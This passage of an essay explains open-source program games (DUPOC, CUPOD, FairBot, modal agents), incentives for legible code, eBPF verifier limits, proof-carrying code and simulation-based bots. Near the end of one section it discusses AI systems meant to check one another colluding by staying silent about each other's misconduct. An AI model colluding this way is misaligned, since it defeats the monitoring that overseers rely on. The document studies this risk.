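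Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by making S itself symmetric. Its axiom about the two action symbols doesn't specify which stands for 0 and which for 1. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k). Exchanging the actions turns DUPOC into CUPOD, CUPOD into DUPOC, and "cooperates" into "defects", so the statement becomes "DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". CUPOD(k) searches for a proof of this second statement with the same budget, so either both searches succeed or both fail.

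If both proof searches succeeded, DUPOC(k) would cooperate and CUPOD(k) would defect. But DUPOC(k) is unexploitable, so this can't happen. Both searches therefore fail, so each program takes its default action. The outcome is (D, C) at every k, which gives DUPOC's designer 3 and CUPOD's designer −1.

Nobody had to find a proof in S that either search fails, because the argument is made outside S, where mathematicians may assume that S is sound. CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k) because its search fails, but the argument also shows that S has no proof of this cooperation with at most k symbols, however large k is. If S had one, DUPOC(k) would have found it and cooperated.

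The symmetry depends on how the sentences refer to programs. If a sentence identified DUPOC(k) by an ordinary number, exchanging the action symbols wouldn't change that number, so the new sentence would still be about DUPOC(k). Duclaux and colleagues instead name each program with an expression that rebuilds its code from the two action symbols, so exchanging the symbols produces the name of the mirror image. They prove the result for this version of S, and it doesn't automatically hold for every proof system that Critch and colleagues allow.

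The same technique doesn't settle the match between DUPOC(k) and CupodTrollBot(k), because the two programs aren't mirror images. Exchanging the actions in CupodTrollBot(k) gives a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent is DUPOC(k), and defects otherwise. The match then becomes CUPOD(k) against this new program, and the outcome is just as hard to determine.

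## When a designer gains by keeping a program simple

CupodTrollBot(k) and TextTrollBot(k) both cooperate with DUPOC(k), but CupodTrollBot's designer may get 3 points less, only because that program is harder to reason about.

### What DUPOC(k) rewards

A designer's payoff depends on what the program does, on whether the other side can prove it within k symbols, and on what the other side does when it finds no proof:

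| The designer's program | Payoff against DUPOC(k) | Payoff against CUPOD(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, and a proof fits | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates, but no proof fits | −1 | 2 |
| Defects, and a proof fits | 0 | 0 |
| Defects, but no proof fits | 0 | 3 |

Critch and colleagues point out that in the first two rows of the DUPOC column, only legible cooperation earns a reward. The designer of a cooperating program made of "spaghetti code" does even worse than the designer of DefectBot, who gets 0. A designer who expects to meet DUPOC(k) and can't make a program's cooperation legible would be better off making the program defect.

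DUPOC(k) also cooperates with programs that themselves reward legible cooperation, roughly the G-fair programs. Each DUPOC in a population therefore gives other designers a reason to submit such programs, and each of those programs also rewards legibility in its opponents. Suppose that a share s of the population rewards legible cooperation and the rest always defect. A legible, unexploitable program that also rewards legible cooperation averages 2s, which beats DefectBot's 0 however small s is. CooperateBot is just as legible, but it loses 1 to every defector and averages 2s − (1 − s), which is positive only if s is more than a third. Critch and colleagues imagine that DUPOCs could have a powerful effect on a population, but they leave open the problem of when the whole population would come to reward legible cooperation.

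The CUPOD column shows the opposite incentive. A cooperating program gains nothing from being readable, because CUPOD(k) cooperates with it anyway, and a defecting program gains 3 from being unreadable. A designer therefore has a reason to write simple code only if enough of the other programs defect when they can't prove that the designer's program will cooperate. Critch and colleagues recommend that institutions about to reveal their inner workings consider moving from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies first, because two CUPOD-like institutions may start defecting against each other as soon as they understand each other.

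### A clause that may cost more than it earns

Suppose a designer has a simple, unexploitable program that gets 2 in every match. The designer considers adding a clause that recognises CooperateBot and defects against it. (The numbers here are an illustration and don't come from any experiment.)

A share p of the opponents are CooperateBots. Against them the clause earns 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. But the clause also lengthens the proof that the program cooperates with everyone else. A share q of the opponents are verifiers whose budget was large enough for the old proof and is too small for the new one. They now defect. The designer's program can't prove that they cooperate, since they don't, so it defects too and gets 0 instead of 2. The average payoff changes by

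p − 2q

and the clause pays only if p is greater than 2q. If 10 per cent of the opponents are CooperateBots, the designer breaks even when the clause loses 5 per cent of them as partners. At 3 per cent the average rises by 0.04, and at 8 per cent it falls by 0.06. A less careful program that goes on cooperating with the verifiers it has lost gets −1 from them, so it needs p to be greater than 3q.

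The factor of 2 arises because mutual cooperation is worth 2 more than mutual defection here, while exploiting a cooperator is worth only 1 more than cooperating with it. Critch and colleagues use another version of the dilemma, in which mutual defection gives each player 1 and the condition becomes p > q.

Some opponents may analyze the clause easily and defect because of it. TitForTatBot, which copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot, defects against any program with such a clause. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, when k is large, TitForTatBot defects against the bounded PrudentBot, which exploits CooperateBot. These opponents also count towards q, and making the clause shorter or clearer wouldn't make them cooperate.

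In Daniel Filan's interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives a reason a designer might set this trap on purpose. The designer can choose at random between CooperateBot and a second program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. (Oesterheld's full scheme continues with a program that checks how the opponent treats the second one, and so on.) An opponent that defects against CooperateBot gains 1 when it faces CooperateBot but loses 2 when it faces the second program. With only these two programs, the opponent gains on average from defecting against CooperateBot if the designer picks CooperateBot more than two thirds of the time.

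These gains depend on verifiers being able to work out what a program does. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, program analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Against such opponents q is 0, and a designer gains nothing by making code legible. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament where many programs searched their opponent's text for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained the right words but defected anyway. A program that only looks cooperative can therefore do well when nobody checks what it does.

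### Which programs spread

Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when successful programs become more common. Their main set has eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD, TitForTatBot, DBot and two others, OBot and EBot, that run their opponent against test programs. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. They used the match results for large k to calculate all the Nash equilibria of the game in which each player picks one of the eight programs, possibly at random.

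The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2. The second is a single equilibrium, a mixture of CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18 and get 1.5 on average. In the third, both always defect and get 0. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player picks it with a probability of at least 1/9.

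In one of these equilibria, players choose CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and DUPOC with probability 1/3. This is the break-even point from the illustration, where p equals 2q. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 3 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2, which is the same as from cooperating. If CooperateBot were any more likely, switching to DefectBot would give a higher average than cooperating. CooperateBot can be part of this equilibrium only because DUPOC removes the gain from defecting.

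To find out which equilibrium a population would reach, the researchers used replicator dynamics, a standard model in which programs meet at random and grow or shrink according to their payoffs:

growth rate of a program's share = its average payoff − the population's average payoff

In a population where a share x of the programs are DUPOCs and the rest are DefectBots, DUPOC averages 2x, because it gets 2 from other DUPOCs and 0 from DefectBots. DefectBot gets 0, so the population averages 2x². DUPOC's growth rate is the difference between these averages, 2x − 2x², which is positive for every x between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when half the population is DUPOC but only about 0.002 when one program in a thousand is. DUPOC can therefore take over from any starting share, but very slowly if it starts out rare.

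Duclaux and colleagues started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot survived together, and in eight only DUPOC was left. DUPOC survived every time, with a final share of at least 15 per cent. The researchers repeated the exercise with other sets of programs, and with the opposite assumption about the matches that depend on the bounded consistency problem:

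| Set of programs | Proofs that a search fails | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven (without CUPOD) | Don't fit | 100% |
| Eight | Don't fit | 100% |
| Eight | Fit | 95.9% |
| Ten (with two troll programs) | Don't fit | 97.5% |
| Twelve (also with CIMCIC and its mirror image) | Don't fit | 100% |

The ten-program set includes a program that targets DUPOC. DupocTrollBot(k) defects if it proves that its opponent is DUPOC(k), and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot. Against it, DefectBot gets 3 and DUPOC gets 0. A designer whose program is short and widely known risks this kind of attack, since a hostile program can recognize it by its text. The attack did limited damage in the simulations. It kept some populations close to full defection for very long periods, but only when DUPOC was already rare.

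### Hidden code and unreadable code

In the experiments so far, every program received its opponent's exact source code. Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program only a list of probabilities, one for each program that the opponent might be. Programs that resemble the real opponent get higher probabilities. The researchers measured resemblance in two ways, by how often two programs take different actions and by how many edits it takes to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's.

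Each experiment has two parameters. Transparency, t, is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes, from 0 (the list reveals nothing) to 1 (it identifies the opponent). Caution, α, is the probability a program requires before it cooperates. With α = 0.8, the modified DUPOC cooperates if the programs that it can prove would cooperate with it have a combined probability of at least 80 per cent. It can now be exploited, because the real opponent may be a program for which it has no such proof.

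For each level of caution there was a lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium:

| Caution α | Threshold, resemblance by actions | Threshold, resemblance by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold, and none did below it. Nearly all of those below it ended in mutual defection, but in three narrow ranges of low transparency the populations cycled. For example, with α = 0.8 and resemblance by actions, every equilibrium is mutual defection at t = 0.47, and every population cooperates at t = 0.48. If proofs that a search fails do fit the budget, populations still cooperate at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

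A theorem in the same paper shows why some transparency is necessary. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player might submit, any information it might receive about its opponent, and any action, the player could submit another program that looks the same to the opponent but takes that action. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

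To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium and one of them cooperates. Its designer could swap it for a program that looks the same but defects. The opponent receives the same information as before, so its action doesn't change, and the designer gains 1. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

Code that is too tangled to analyze within the proof budget has a similar effect to secret code. Suppose one tangled program cooperates with DUPOC(k) and another defects, and neither action can be proved in k symbols or fewer. DUPOC(k) defects against both, so the designer of the cooperating program gains by switching to the defecting one.

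Unreadable public code differs from hidden code because its designer can choose to write something simpler. If all code is hidden, an honest designer can't show that a program cooperates, because some defecting program looks the same. If the code is public, the designer can submit a program with a short proof that it cooperates. The proof system is sound, so no defecting program has such a proof, and the theorem doesn't apply. Unreadable code can also still be compared, so two copies of a tangled ExactCopy would match and cooperate. And a verifier with a larger budget may be able to prove that a program cooperates when DUPOC(k) can't.

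A more serious difficulty is that the published code may not be the code that runs. Critch and colleagues assume that each program comes with a valid copy of its source. Without that assumption, DUPOC(k) may prove that the published program cooperates while a different program chooses the opponent's action. If a share r of apparently cooperative opponents publish a false copy and defect, DUPOC(k) averages 2(1 − r) − r, or 2 − 3r, against apparently cooperative opponents as a whole. This is better than mutual defection if r is below two thirds. But each designer gains 1 by publishing a false copy and defecting, so r is unlikely to stay low. If everyone can publish false copies without detection, the theorem predicts mutual defection.

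Simple code doesn't prevent this, since a short program is as easy to fake as a long one. The players need an independent way to check which program is running. For institutions, Critch and colleagues imagine representatives who inspect each other's policies, culture and personnel and attach their records to a joint statement. Test runs are a weaker check because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a player whose opponent sees only certain test results can behave differently on every other input. Tests therefore deter defection only if the program can't tell a test from a real match.

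### Putting a price on complexity

The experiments of Duclaux and colleagues do not test whether simplicity is selected, because they don't penalise designers for longer code or longer proof searches. The results hold for large k, where a proof that any of the cooperative survivors cooperates fits easily. Partial transparency varies how much information a program has about who its opponent is, but doesn't make any program's code harder to analyse. A test of simplicity would need short and convoluted versions of the same program, and verifiers whose proof-length limits are too small for some of them.

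Older work on repeated games, in which the same players meet many times, addresses more directly when a designer gains from simplicity. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He received 14 entries for the first tournament and 62 for the second. Tit for Tat, the simplest program in the first tournament, won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. In his essay *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod names four properties that tended to make a strategy successful: avoiding unnecessary conflict, responding when the other player defects without cause, forgiving afterwards, and behaving clearly enough that the other player can recognise the pattern and adapt to it.

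Axelrod also describes entries that made random choices according to rules so complex that the other programs couldn't distinguish them from pure chance, in a passage quoted in the reading notes *The evolution of cooperation* (2022). A player who seems to act at random also seems unresponsive, so the others have no reason to cooperate with that player. Similarly, DUPOC(k) doesn't cooperate with code it can't analyse.

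Axelrod's tournaments don't isolate the effect of clarity, though, because Tit for Tat had all four properties at once. Its success also depended on which programs it met. When the starting population is all 26 finite automata (simple machines with internal states) with at most two states, the unforgiving strategy GRIM does extremely well. GRIM cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, which is no harder to understand than Tit for Tat. Axelrod's players also learned about each other from many rounds of moves, whereas players in a one-shot program game can learn only from each other's code.

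In 1986 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which each player chooses a finite automaton to play a repeated game. Each player wants the highest average payoff and, between machines that earn the same, prefers the one with fewer states. Tit for Tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for retaliating. Two copies of it always cooperate and never use the retaliating state, so either player would rather switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates. Two copies of Tit for Tat are therefore not in equilibrium. Once one player has switched, the other can earn more by always defecting.

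Cooperation can survive a penalty on extra states if the machines use every state they have. In a later version of the model by Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein, players choose their machines once, at the start. Suppose both choose a machine that begins by defecting, starts to cooperate once the other machine has defected too, and returns to defecting if the other defects again. The two machines defect once and then cooperate forever, for a long-run average of 2 per round. A single-state machine would do worse against this one, since always cooperating gets −1 each round and always defecting averages 1.5.

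The same problem could arise in a program game. Suppose a proof search reduces its designer's payoff by a small amount c per match. In a population of DUPOCs, each DUPOC gets 2 − c, while a CooperateBot gets 2 because it doesn't search. CooperateBots would spread, and once they made up more than two thirds of the population, DefectBots would earn more than 2. This reduction therefore favours a simple program whose spread makes defection profitable. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots might prevent this by driving out CooperateBots, and they want future population models to account for the extra computation that PrudentBot's proof search requires.

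Rubinstein's players are penalized for the complexity of their own machines whoever they meet, whereas the designer in the p and q example is penalized only when a verifier can't follow the program and defects. The first penalty can remove the verifiers from a population, and without verifiers the second penalty doesn't arise.

### When simplicity is the wrong goal

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player has no reason to help an opponent read its code. Oesterheld mentions stock-trading programs, whose owners don't want competitors to know how the programs work. In a passage reproduced on Quotewise, Axelrod makes the same point about chess and contrasts chess with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player needs the other's cooperation. The case for making code easy to read applies only where both sides can gain from cooperating.

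Even in a zero-sum game, readable code needn't be a disadvantage. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A program that always shows heads loses every time to an opponent who has read it, but one that flips a fair coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does, provided the opponent can't predict the flip. Every finite zero-sum game has a strategy that a player can publish without lowering the payoff it guarantees. The player gives up the chance to earn more than that from weak opponents.

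Simplicity may also make a program worse at its job. A program in the Prisoner's Dilemma only has to choose between two actions, but a program that manages a company's contracts has to do much more. If extra code earns b more in every match but makes a share q of opponents stop cooperating, it is worth adding when b is greater than 2q. With b = 0.1, it is worth adding if fewer than 5 per cent of opponents stop cooperating. The designer may be able to add the code without losing their cooperation, because the proof only has to cover the code that affects whether the program cooperates, and the designer could also supply a proof along with the program.

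Designers have less reason to simplify if verifiers have larger budgets. Once every verifier can follow the clause that exploits CooperateBot, only opponents such as TitForTatBot still count towards q. Provers are improving quickly, so a program that was too complicated for them last year may be manageable now. But when tests interact so that each one doubles the number of cases, a verifier with ten times the budget can handle only about three more tests. A budget that grows with the length of the code also fails to keep up with the number of cases.

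Simple or familiar code also saves verifiers time, even if their budgets are ample. Critch and colleagues observe that two DUPOCs would finish in a tiny fraction of a second if each tried the known proof of their cooperation first. That proof has to match how both programs are written, so Critch and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much the programs may vary and how quickly they can be verified. A designer gains by staying close to a common standard if the other side has a deadline.

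Finally, cooperation between two programs may harm third parties, whose losses the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma leave out. If two sellers' pricing programs cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about AI systems that are supposed to check one another, for example when one model has to report another's misconduct. If each model would gain by reporting the other but both do better when both stay silent, mutual cooperation is collusion, and the transparency that helps the two models cooperate defeats the purpose of the check. The researchers conclude that designers of these systems should control how much the systems can learn about each other.

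That conclusion concerns what the programs can read about each other, and a regulator can still require readable code for its own use. A clause such as "cooperate if the other side cooperates" is easier for a regulator to find in a short program than in a convoluted one. But if the programs can read the same code, simplifying it for the regulator also makes it easier for them to collude.

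## Making a complicated program easy to reason about

A program that manages a company's contracts can't be as short as DUPOC(k). Its designer can still choose how to organise the code, how much of it another program has to analyse, and what to send along with it.

### Code written with its proof in mind

Programmers had this aim long before anyone applied it to program games. In a 1968 letter against the "go to" statement, which makes a program jump to another line, Dijkstra argued that people understand fixed relations well but are bad at picturing a process that unfolds over time. He therefore wanted a program's text to correspond as closely as possible to what happens when it runs. In a program without jumps, a reader can describe how far a run has got by giving the current line and the number of passes through each loop around it. With unrestricted jumps, many routes may lead to the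 same line, and an invariant at that line has to hold for all of them.

In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, Dijkstra advised programmers to develop a program and its proof together, rather than look for a proof afterwards, and to stick to programs that a person can fully understand. Tony Hoare said in his 1980 Turing Award lecture that a designer can make a program so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones, and that the first is far more difficult. A program with no obvious deficiencies may still fail to get DUPOC(k) to cooperate, because DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof, within the length limit set by k, that the other program will cooperate.

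People who verify software for a living give similar advice. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 of them and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twelve stressed the value of dividing a proof into modules, and five reported rewriting code to make a proof succeed. One described simplifying the code until the verifier accepted it, then working back towards the original. Brugger and colleagues conclude that designing a program for verification can significantly reduce the effort of verifying it. Their evidence is the interviewees' own accounts rather than measurements, and 17 of the 30 help develop tools that they use.

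### A language in which one can calculate the outcome

Designers can also agree to write in a language that leaves out whatever makes programs hard to analyse. Barasz and colleagues define one for program games. Its programs, called modal agents, choose their action only according to what Peano Arithmetic can prove about the opponent's actions, either against the program itself or against simpler modal agents. Each modal agent X has a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z,

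X cooperates with Z ⇔ φ(Z cooperates with X, Z cooperates with Y₁, …, Z cooperates with Yₙ)

where Y₁ to Yₙ are the simpler agents. Every statement about Z in φ must be inside a □, which here means "Peano Arithmetic proves that". FairBot's formula, for example, is □(Z cooperates with FairBot).

A program counts as a modal agent, however long its code is, if Peano Arithmetic proves that it cooperates exactly when its formula is true. Once that is proved, nobody has to look at the code again, because Barasz and colleagues prove that the formulas alone determine whether two modal agents cooperate with each other. An algorithm can calculate the outcome from the formulas without searching for a proof.

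The calculation goes through levels, starting at 0. At each level, □φ counts as true if φ was true at every lower level. Every □φ counts as true at level 0, because there are no lower levels. After finitely many levels the actions stop changing, and the programs take these final actions.

| Level | FairBot, FairBot | FairBot, DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D |
| 1 | C, C | D, D |
| 2 and above | C, C | D, D |

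Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at level 0 only because every □ statement is true there. From level 1 on, it defects because DefectBot defected at level 0. Two FairBots cooperate at every level, because each cooperated at all the levels below. The rule for □ already incorporates Löb's theorem, so you don't need to apply the theorem separately when doing the calculation.

A restricted language can also protect programs that would be vulnerable outside it. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot can exploit JustBot, which cooperates while the other program defects. No modal agent can do this, because FairBot and JustBot provably take the same action against every modal agent, and a modal agent must treat such programs alike. ExactCopy can treat them differently,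 so it isn't a modal agent.

The restriction has drawbacks. A modal agent that never checks how its opponent acts toward a third program can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. PrudentBot does both by checking how its opponent acts toward DefectBot. The calculation also assumes unlimited proof searches, so it doesn't show how much searching a real program would need to do.

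An outcome that is easy to calculate may still be bad for both sides. WaitFairBot is a family of modal agents, each with a number K. Each agent defects at levels 0 to K whatever its opponent does, and only then begins to respond to cooperation. FairBot has started defecting by level 1, so the two end up defecting against each other. Barasz and colleagues report that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot also ends up in mutual defection with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

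### Coding rules for critical software

Few useful programs can be written as a formula like FairBot's, so engineers use ordinary languages with milder restrictions. In 2006 Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published ten rules for safety-critical programs in the language C. They forbid jumps and recursion (procedures that call themselves). Every loop must have a fixed upper limit on its number of passes, and a checking tool must be able to confirm that limit. A procedure should fit on one sheet of paper, about 60 lines. The rules also restrict pointers, which often cause aliasing (two names for one object).

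Another rule limits instructions that include or leave out parts of the code when the program is built. Holzmann points out that ten of these instructions can produce 1,024 versions of a program, the same as the number of paths through TenTests.

These rules remove some common causes of long proofs, but they don't guarantee short ones. Seesaw has no loops and would fit on a page, but a prover may have to go through all 1,024 paths unless somebody notices that its count is always 0 or 3. GoldbachUpTo's main loop has a fixed upper limit, but the limit is 10¹⁰⁰, which is too high for a prover to check every iteration.

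### A verifier with a fixed budget

Linux's eBPF system lets users run their own programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), eBPF has been in the kernel since December 2014. A faulty program there could crash the whole machine, so a verifier automatically tries to prove that each eBPF program is safe before it runs, and rejects the program if the proof fails. DUPOC(k) similarly defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

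The verifier follows the program's paths one instruction at a time and tracks what each stored value could be. According to the kernel documentation, *bpf design QA*, this analysis is limited to 1 million instructions, with a separate limit on successive branches. Unprivileged users can't load programs longer than 4,096 instructions. Privileged users had the same limit until the change described in *bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size*, where Alexei Starovoitov wrote that success would depend only on the verifier's "smartness" and no longer on the program's size.

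In effect, Linux replaced a limit on the length of the program with a limit on the work of checking it. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) explains that only a program without branches could have a million instructions. Suppose a program has ten tests, followed by 1,000 more instructions. If the verifier went through those instructions once for each of the 1,024 possible paths, it would check over a million instructions and exceed its limit. The verifier avoids some of this repetition by abandoning a path when an earlier one has covered the same situation.

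Developers often have to rewrite safe programs to get them accepted. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, examined 72 such changes in three popular eBPF projects and confirmed that the original program was safe every time. The most common remedy, in 27 of the 72, was to simplify a program or split it into smaller ones. BMC, which speeds up a widely used data cache, needed only two programs in principle, but its developers had to divide it into seven that hand over to one another. They also had to limit how much data it could handle, because its loops still produced too many branches. (Linux has since raised the limit that BMC ran into.)

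Shorter code isn't always easier to verify. In the networking project Cilium, developers had used a jump so that two cases could share code. Where the cases met, the verifier no longer treated a value as a pointer, so it rejected the program. The developers moved the shared check into a procedure whose code the compiler copies into each case. This kept the two paths separate, and the verifier accepted the program.

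Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections on a recent version of Linux. The source code was at fault in 191. In the other 44 it was correct, and the problem was in the compiler (18), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). They collected these cases from bug reports, help forums and the kernel's tests, so the proportions may not hold for eBPF programs in general.

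The verifier's error messages show where it stopped, which can be well after the line that caused the problem. Zheng and colleagues built a tool that looks for the point where the program lost the fact needed for the proof. The language model Qwen3.6 27B repaired 38 of 75 faulty programs at the first attempt when given the tool's report, compared with 22 when given the raw log. A failed search by DUPOC(k) gives a designer even less information than the raw log, so designers of programs for such games would presumably benefit from a similar tool.

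The verifier is itself a complicated program. *SafeBPF* (2024) reports that the verifier's code more than doubled in four years and that researchers have formally verified only parts of it. A mistake in the verifier could make it accept an unsafe program, just as a false axiom in S could lead DUPOC(k) to cooperate with a defector. Making a verifier accept more programs therefore has a drawback if the extra code makes the verifier harder to trust.

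### A small rule around a complicated part

A designer can sometimes avoid proving anything about a complicated part by adding a simple rule that makes its behaviour irrelevant. Suppose that a supplier cooperates by delivering goods within 30 days, and that a planner with 50,000 lines of code picks the day:

```
def Supplier(buyer):
    day = planner(buyer)
    if day is not a whole number from 1 to 30:
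        day = 30
    return "deliver on day " + day
```

The proof that Supplier cooperates has two cases. If the planner returns a whole number from 1 to 30, the rule leaves it unchanged. If the planner returns anything else, the rule changes it to 30. Supplier delivers in time in both cases. Neither case depends on how the planner works, so the supplier can replace the planner without a new proof.

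The proof assumes that the planner finishes and that it can't change the rule or the value of `day` after the check. The designer can ensure this by running the planner separately, stopping it after a fixed number of steps, and treating a missing answer as invalid. The planner's code still adds to the program's length, so DUPOC(1,000) may defect against Supplier as it does against LongButPlain, although FlexDUPOC's allowance would be large enough.

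Jia and colleagues use a similar idea in Rex, their replacement for eBPF. The eBPF verifier has to prove that each program will finish. Rex doesn't need this proof because it uses a timer to stop any program that runs too long. Rex programs are written in a safe subset of Rust, whose compiler rules out many errors, and Rex performs other checks while the program runs. The team rewrote BMC in Rex and found the new code cleaner and simpler.

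The disadvantage is that the kernel has to trust the Rust compiler and the tools around it. *SafeBPF* says the Rust ecosystem has about 1.6 million lines of code. It also objects to an earlier Rust-based design because the kernel could no longer check programs itself and would have to rely on a trusted party's signature. In a program game, such a signature would help only if both players trusted the signer.

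A rule like Supplier's doesn't work if the action must depend on the complicated part. If the supplier should deliver unless the planner classifies the buyer as a fraud, proving that it will deliver requires proving that the planner won't classify this buyer as one. Sometimes the complicated part can produce an answer that is hard to find but easy to check. In the verified compiler CompCert, unverified code assigns variables to processor registers, and a small checker that has been proved correct accepts or rejects the result. Mistakes in the unverified code then don't make the compiler's output wrong.

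### Sending the proof with the program

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, and a blind search might have to go through all of them. If checking time is proportional to the proof's length, as Critch and colleagues assume, a computer that handles a million symbols per second can check a 1,000-symbol proof in a thousandth of a second.

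George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference in 1996 in a method they called proof-carrying code. The receiver, who will run the program, first publishes the safety rules the program must obey. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys them. The receiver works out from the program which formula must be true for it to obey the rules, and checks that the proof establishes that formula. The receiver doesn't have to trust the supplier or know how the supplier found the proof. If somebody changes the program on the way, either the check fails or the changed program still obeys the rules.

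Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that run inside the kernel and select network traffic. (eBPF grew out of an earlier system for packet filters.) Checking each proof took one to three milliseconds, after which the filter ran without further safety checks.

DUPOC(k) could save time, without changing its action, by checking a supplied proof first and starting its own search only if that proof fails. Critch and colleagues note that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate almost at once if they start with the right proof. They conjecture that an ordinary home computer could run such a match with an existing proof assistant. They list this as an open problem, along with how much the two programs could differ before the approach stopped working.

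A designer can't paste the proof into the program as a comment if the statement to be proved includes the whole source code, because the proof would be longer than the source code containing it. The designer can instead send the proof as a separate file, or the players can agree that proofs are about the code with comments removed.

A program such as DUPOC(k) cooperates with some opponents and not with others, and its designer may not know which opponent it will meet. The designer can still prove in advance that the program is G-fair, meaning that it cooperates whenever S has a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. The same proof of G-fairness works for every opponent. If both designers supply such a proof, the programs only have to add the standard argument from Löb's theorem.

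Supplying a proof saves time but doesn't make the proof shorter. If GoldbachUpTo has no proof shorter than 10⁹⁹ symbols, its designer has no proof short enough to be useful. Each change to the program may also require a new proof, and 12 of the 29 people in the study by Brugger and colleagues raised the problem of keeping proofs up to date.

### Running the opponent instead

A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. The difficulty is that two programs that both do this would run each other forever. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld published a simple solution, a program called ϵGroundedFairBot:

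```
def EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    run opponent against EpsilonGroundedFairBot
    return the same action
```

Here ε is a small probability. When two copies meet, each usually runs the other, which usually runs the first again, and so on. At each stage, the program has probability ε of cooperating without running the other, and the earlier stages then copy that action. The chain ends with probability 1, and both programs cooperate. This takes (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 99 when ε is 0.01.

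Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability q. ϵGroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With this Prisoner's Dilemma's payoffs, the opponent gains 3 if ϵGroundedFairBot cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates itself, so on average it gets

3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q

As long as ε is less than 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with q, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. If ε is 0.01, DefectBot gets only 0.03 on average. But ϵGroundedFairBot is still slightly exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and loses 0.01 on average.

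The program can run its opponent's code without analyzing it. It doesn't need the invariant to run Seesaw, and it would run a version with a thousand interacting tests in the same way. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give large neural networks as an example of programs that another program can run even though it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about them.

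Simulation can settle some matches that depend on a failed proof search. When ϵGroundedFairBot runs CupodTrollBot(k), it only has to wait for CupodTrollBot(k)'s proof search to fail, after which CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates. This works whether or not S has a short proof that the search will fail. But a blind search through every string of up to 1,000 symbols would never finish in practice, and neither would a run of GoldbachUpTo. With simulation, the running time of the opponent's code matters more than how complicated the code is.

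Programs that simulate can also cooperate with programs that prove. Oesterheld told Filan that ϵGroundedFairBot cooperates with a program like CIMCIC, which searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The proof is easy because ϵGroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies the other program's action. Both programs therefore cooperate, though ϵGroundedFairBot has to run CIMCIC's proof search in order to copy it.

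Filan suggested that the long chain of simulations is wasteful, since a smaller ε makes it longer without changing the outcome. Oesterheld agreed and proposed that a compiler could detect that every stage passes on the same action when both programs are copies of ϵGroundedFairBot, and then skip the simulations. This is a limited form of proof, and it works only if the compiler can recognise the opponent's code.

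#### More than two players

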